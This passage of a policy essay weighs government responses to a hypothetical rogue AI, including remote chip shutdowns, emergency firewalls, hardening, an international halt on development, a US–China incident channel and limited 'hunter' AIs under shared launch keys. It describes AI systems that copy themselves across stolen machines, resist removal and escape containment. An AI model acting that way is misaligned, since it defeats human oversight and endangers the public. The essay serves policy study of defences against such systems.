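The power to disable chips remotely would be an even more attractive target. Anyone who stole it could switch off defenders' computers. A government could also use it to threaten a company it disliked, a risk that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes hard to dismiss. Wasinger and Yang acknowledge the danger of abuse and would require rapid independent authorisation, subsequent review by the courts and Congress, and automatic expiry of every order.

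Wasinger and Yang's proposal for foreign AI is weaker. An emergency firewall could block traffic from a data centre abroad, but it couldn't stop copies already running in the United States. State hackers often attack through American home routers, and a hostile AI could do the same. Wasinger and Yang admit that no national firewall would be enough alone. They also want Congress to make sure that nobody uses the firewall for censorship.

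The government may adopt parts of this. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force's mission as confronting AI threats without heavy regulation, which suits a narrow emergency power better than a broad licensing system. But RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures in early 2025 and were pessimistic about most of them. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The break-ins of 2026 may have changed some of the experts' minds.

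### Riding out an attack

Hardening means making computers, power stations and other systems difficult to attack and quick to recover. Defenders don't have to identify the attacker first, so hardening would help against a rogue AI, an enemy state or a criminal.

Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that checks for a cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act, and physical controls that let people shut down energy systems quickly. These are meant to impose mathematical and physical limits that even a very intelligent AI can't get round. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that safeguards able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from a rogue state or an AI company trying to seize power, and would make openly released models much less dangerous. These benefits would be large, but they depend on safeguards that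 nobody has yet demonstrated against a superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher also wants countries to prepare for the damage their own emergency measures would cause, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. In the calculation above, if these preparations reduced the cost of a national shutdown from $1 billion to $200 million, officials could justify a shutdown when the chance of a real emergency was 10 per cent instead of 50 per cent. They could then act much earlier, when the AI had fewer copies.

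Hardening can pay for itself even if no rogue AI ever appears. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become routine, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. He argues that a country which handles these incidents well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI earlier. Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI, before losses from incidents. One starts now and loses $40 billion a year to incidents, while the other starts two years later and loses $20 billion. The second country catches up eight years after the first one starts. A hunter AI kept for emergencies would bring no comparable financial benefit in ordinary years.

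Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies similar thinking to rivalry between states. It calls for a tougher AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival has less to gain by striking. It doesn't try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The strategy is designed mainly with hostile states in mind, and it would not deter a rogue AI that didn't care about the balance of power, though the tougher systems would still be harder for such an AI to enter.

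*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted on a blog, lists the strategy's measures as including dispersal and two new agencies, one to respond to threats and one to monitor foreign AI. The reviewer thinks RAND underestimates the cost and the delays that new agencies bring, and warns that China could see the hardening as preparation for a confrontation. This is a fair concern, but a backup generator is much easier to recognise as defensive than an AI built to break into computers.

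Spreading AI across more sites makes it harder for an enemy to destroy, but also harder for its owners to shut down. Wasinger and Yang's emergency brake relies on computing power being concentrated in large data centres. A government that adopted both dispersal and the brake would need a tested way to shut down every site.

The bigger problem is that replacing old equipment across a country takes years, and AI is already good at finding flaws. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that strengthening existing systems won't be enough and that the United States also needs entirely new elements of defence. That argument supports new research, but it doesn't show that an autonomous hunter should be one of those elements.

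### An agreement to halt development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the most dangerous AI from being built. They think superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. The coalition would limit AI development for as long as safety research needs, possibly for decades.

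The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training that used more than 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than some well-known 2025 models needed. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

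The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. This is probably the most controversial part of the plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match a prohibited training run with a hundredth of the computing and would not need approval.

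The agreement would reduce the chance that anyone needs a hunter. Its chip register would also help the authorities find and close the sites a rogue AI was using, and an AI would struggle to assemble a large hidden cluster. But the agreement wouldn't remove AI that already exists. The adaptive worm in the laboratory needed only one graphics processor for its reasoning, far below the limit. Since the proposal first appeared in late 2025, models have also learned to capture AISI's hardest cyber range. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that controlling use is more invasive.

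They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. An American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want every country to take part. The coalition would press countries that refused, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting their projects. That might work against a small state, but hardly if China or the United States broke the agreement. Mazarr, criticising MAIM, says that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

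Governments could abuse the agreement by using its inspections to spy on companies or harass researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous for democracy, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They favour narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They tell critics who would rather build better defences that attackers may get powerful AI before defenders finish hardening their systems. The National Academies also expect attackers to have the advantage at first, at least in cybersecurity.

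### A channel to Beijing

The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Wasinger and Yang later called for a crisis channel with Beijing but did not mention this one. They want to build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

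A channel between the two governments would let one ask the other to close a data centre, which is quicker and safer than attacking it. It could also help to establish whether an attack was deliberate, but only if the two sides did more than talk. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack from Chinese servers is the work of a rogue AI. If the Chinese government would deny responsibility 99 per cent of the time when innocent and 90 per cent of the time when guilty, a denial raises the officials' estimate only to 52 per cent.

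Switching off the servers and sharing their records would be much better evidence, because a guilty government would be reluctant to do it. If an innocent government would do this 70 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent, the estimate rises to about 88 per cent. The two governments should therefore agree in advance which records they would share and who could order a shutdown. A channel without those arrangements could easily become another place to exchange denials, and a dishonest state could use it to delay a response.

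The table compares the plans, assuming that governments had prepared each one properly.

| Plan | Known data centre | Scattered copies | Hostile state's AI | Speed | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Poor, because of shielding | Poor, and hugely destructive | Could start a nuclear war | Fast, with gaps between pulses | Cover for a nuclear attack |
| Internet shutdown | Unnecessary | Slows them but removes none | Blocks some attacks | Up to a day or more | Censorship |
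| Emergency brake and firewall | Good | Reaches only sites under a lawful order | Blocks some traffic | Hours | Threats against companies |
| Hardening and Rideout | Limits the damage | Slows their spread | Good if finished in time | Years to build | Fairly low |
| Halt agreement | Prevents some new threats | Removes none | Good only if the state complies | Years to negotiate | Surveillance of researchers |
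| US–China channel | Good if the other side cooperates | Helps in two countries | Poor if the state is lying | Minutes to make contact | Deception and delay |

### Copies on foreign and stolen machines

Supporters of a hunter-killer AI can rightly point out that none of these plans would delete a copy from a stolen machine in an uncooperative country. International cooperation only partly solves this problem. If each of the thirty governments in the opening example independently had a 90 per cent chance of acting quickly, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 4 per cent, and on average three would not.

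Even so, the copies in those three countries might be much weaker than the original. If the other 27 had closed the data centres the rogue AI was using, it might be left with office computers and cameras, and patching would make new machines harder to take over. Gruetzemacher accepts that a rogue AI may survive containment, as long as it can no longer operate freely. The authorities could then remove the remaining copies over months, as Sekoia and the FBI did with PlugX.

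This reply fails if the remaining copies are still dangerous. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly modest agents that would be hard to remove because they would be spread across cloud servers and consumer devices and would keep copying themselves. If such a swarm could do serious damage on cheap hardware, closing data centres wouldn't be enough. A hunter would be most useful in this case.

Removing the copies that a shutdown leaves running would also be a hunter AI's hardest job, because it can miss dormant or sealed copies, and the countries that refuse to help are the ones most likely to treat its arrival as an attack. A fair comparison is therefore between a shutdown that leaves some copies running and a hunter that also leaves some and might start a conflict or escape.

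### A hunter with limits

Several middle positions would keep some of a hunter's abilities. The most modest is a hunter that works only on its own government's networks. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system" that includes AI that can fight back against malicious AI. On a government's own machines, such a system would not need secret flaws to gain access, and its operators could record its actions and stop it. Project Griffin already aims at something similar for the Army, though its agents block attackers and repair systems instead of pursuing a rogue AI.

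Companies could also enrol their own computers. If the hunter kept those machines clear of the rogue, they would slow its spread as patched machines do. In the earlier illustration, the number of copies would begin to fall only once patched and enrolled machines together made up about 71 per cent of the total. That is a high target for a voluntary scheme, but each enrolled machine would help to slow the spread even if the target were not met.

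Research without deployment would go further in one respect, because it could test a hunter against an AI that resists removal, which has not yet been done. A government should decide before the trials what result would end the programme, because otherwise its supporters could easily use a failed trial to argue for a larger budget. The government might stop, for instance, if technicians with ordinary tools removed as many copies as the hunter did, or if the controls needed to keep the hunter within its permitted scope made it lose to the AI.

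A government that might send a hunter onto other people's machines would need rules before an emergency. These could be modeled on Wasinger and Yang's safeguards for shutdowns, with independent approval, automatic expiry and a later review. They would also have to cover whose machines the hunter may enter and how its operators would recall it. The government would have to try containment first, test the hunter on captured copies of the rogue AI, and tell software companies about the flaws the hunter used as soon as it was safe.

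Gruetzemacher's categories leave it somewhat unclear how much approval this should require. He lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures but puts Vermeer's tools in the next class up, alongside network shutdowns. The difference makes sense if the milder kind stays inside one facility. Once a hunter can enter someone else's network, its operators should need approval at least as senior as for shutting that network down.

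Publishing all the rules would help a rogue AI exploit them. The government could make public who may authorise a launch and how long it may last, while keeping the technical limits secret and letting a few outside inspectors see them. A frightened leader could also ignore written rules. Splitting the launch key between two institutions would make that harder, though it could delay a justified launch.

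States could share control in the same way. This would ease a problem with Bengio's proposed laboratories, where a single member might block a response or recklessly start one. Suppose five states hold keys, and each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a launch in a real emergency and a 5 per cent chance of approving one in a false alarm.

| Keys needed to launch | Launch in a real emergency | Launch in a false alarm |
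|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Almost certain | 23% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | Almost none |

Requiring three keys looks much better than either extreme, but the real advantage would be smaller because all five governments might rely on the same misleading evidence. Each government would also learn how the hunter broke into computers and could use that knowledge against the others.

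Governments could avoid some of this by sharing ways to recognise the rogue AI while each ran its own hunter AI on its own territory, much as Sekoia let each country decide what to do about its own PlugX infections. No government would have to let a foreign AI into its networks. But copies of the rogue AI would still survive in any state that refused to search, and other states would have to choose between isolating that state's networks and entering them without permission.
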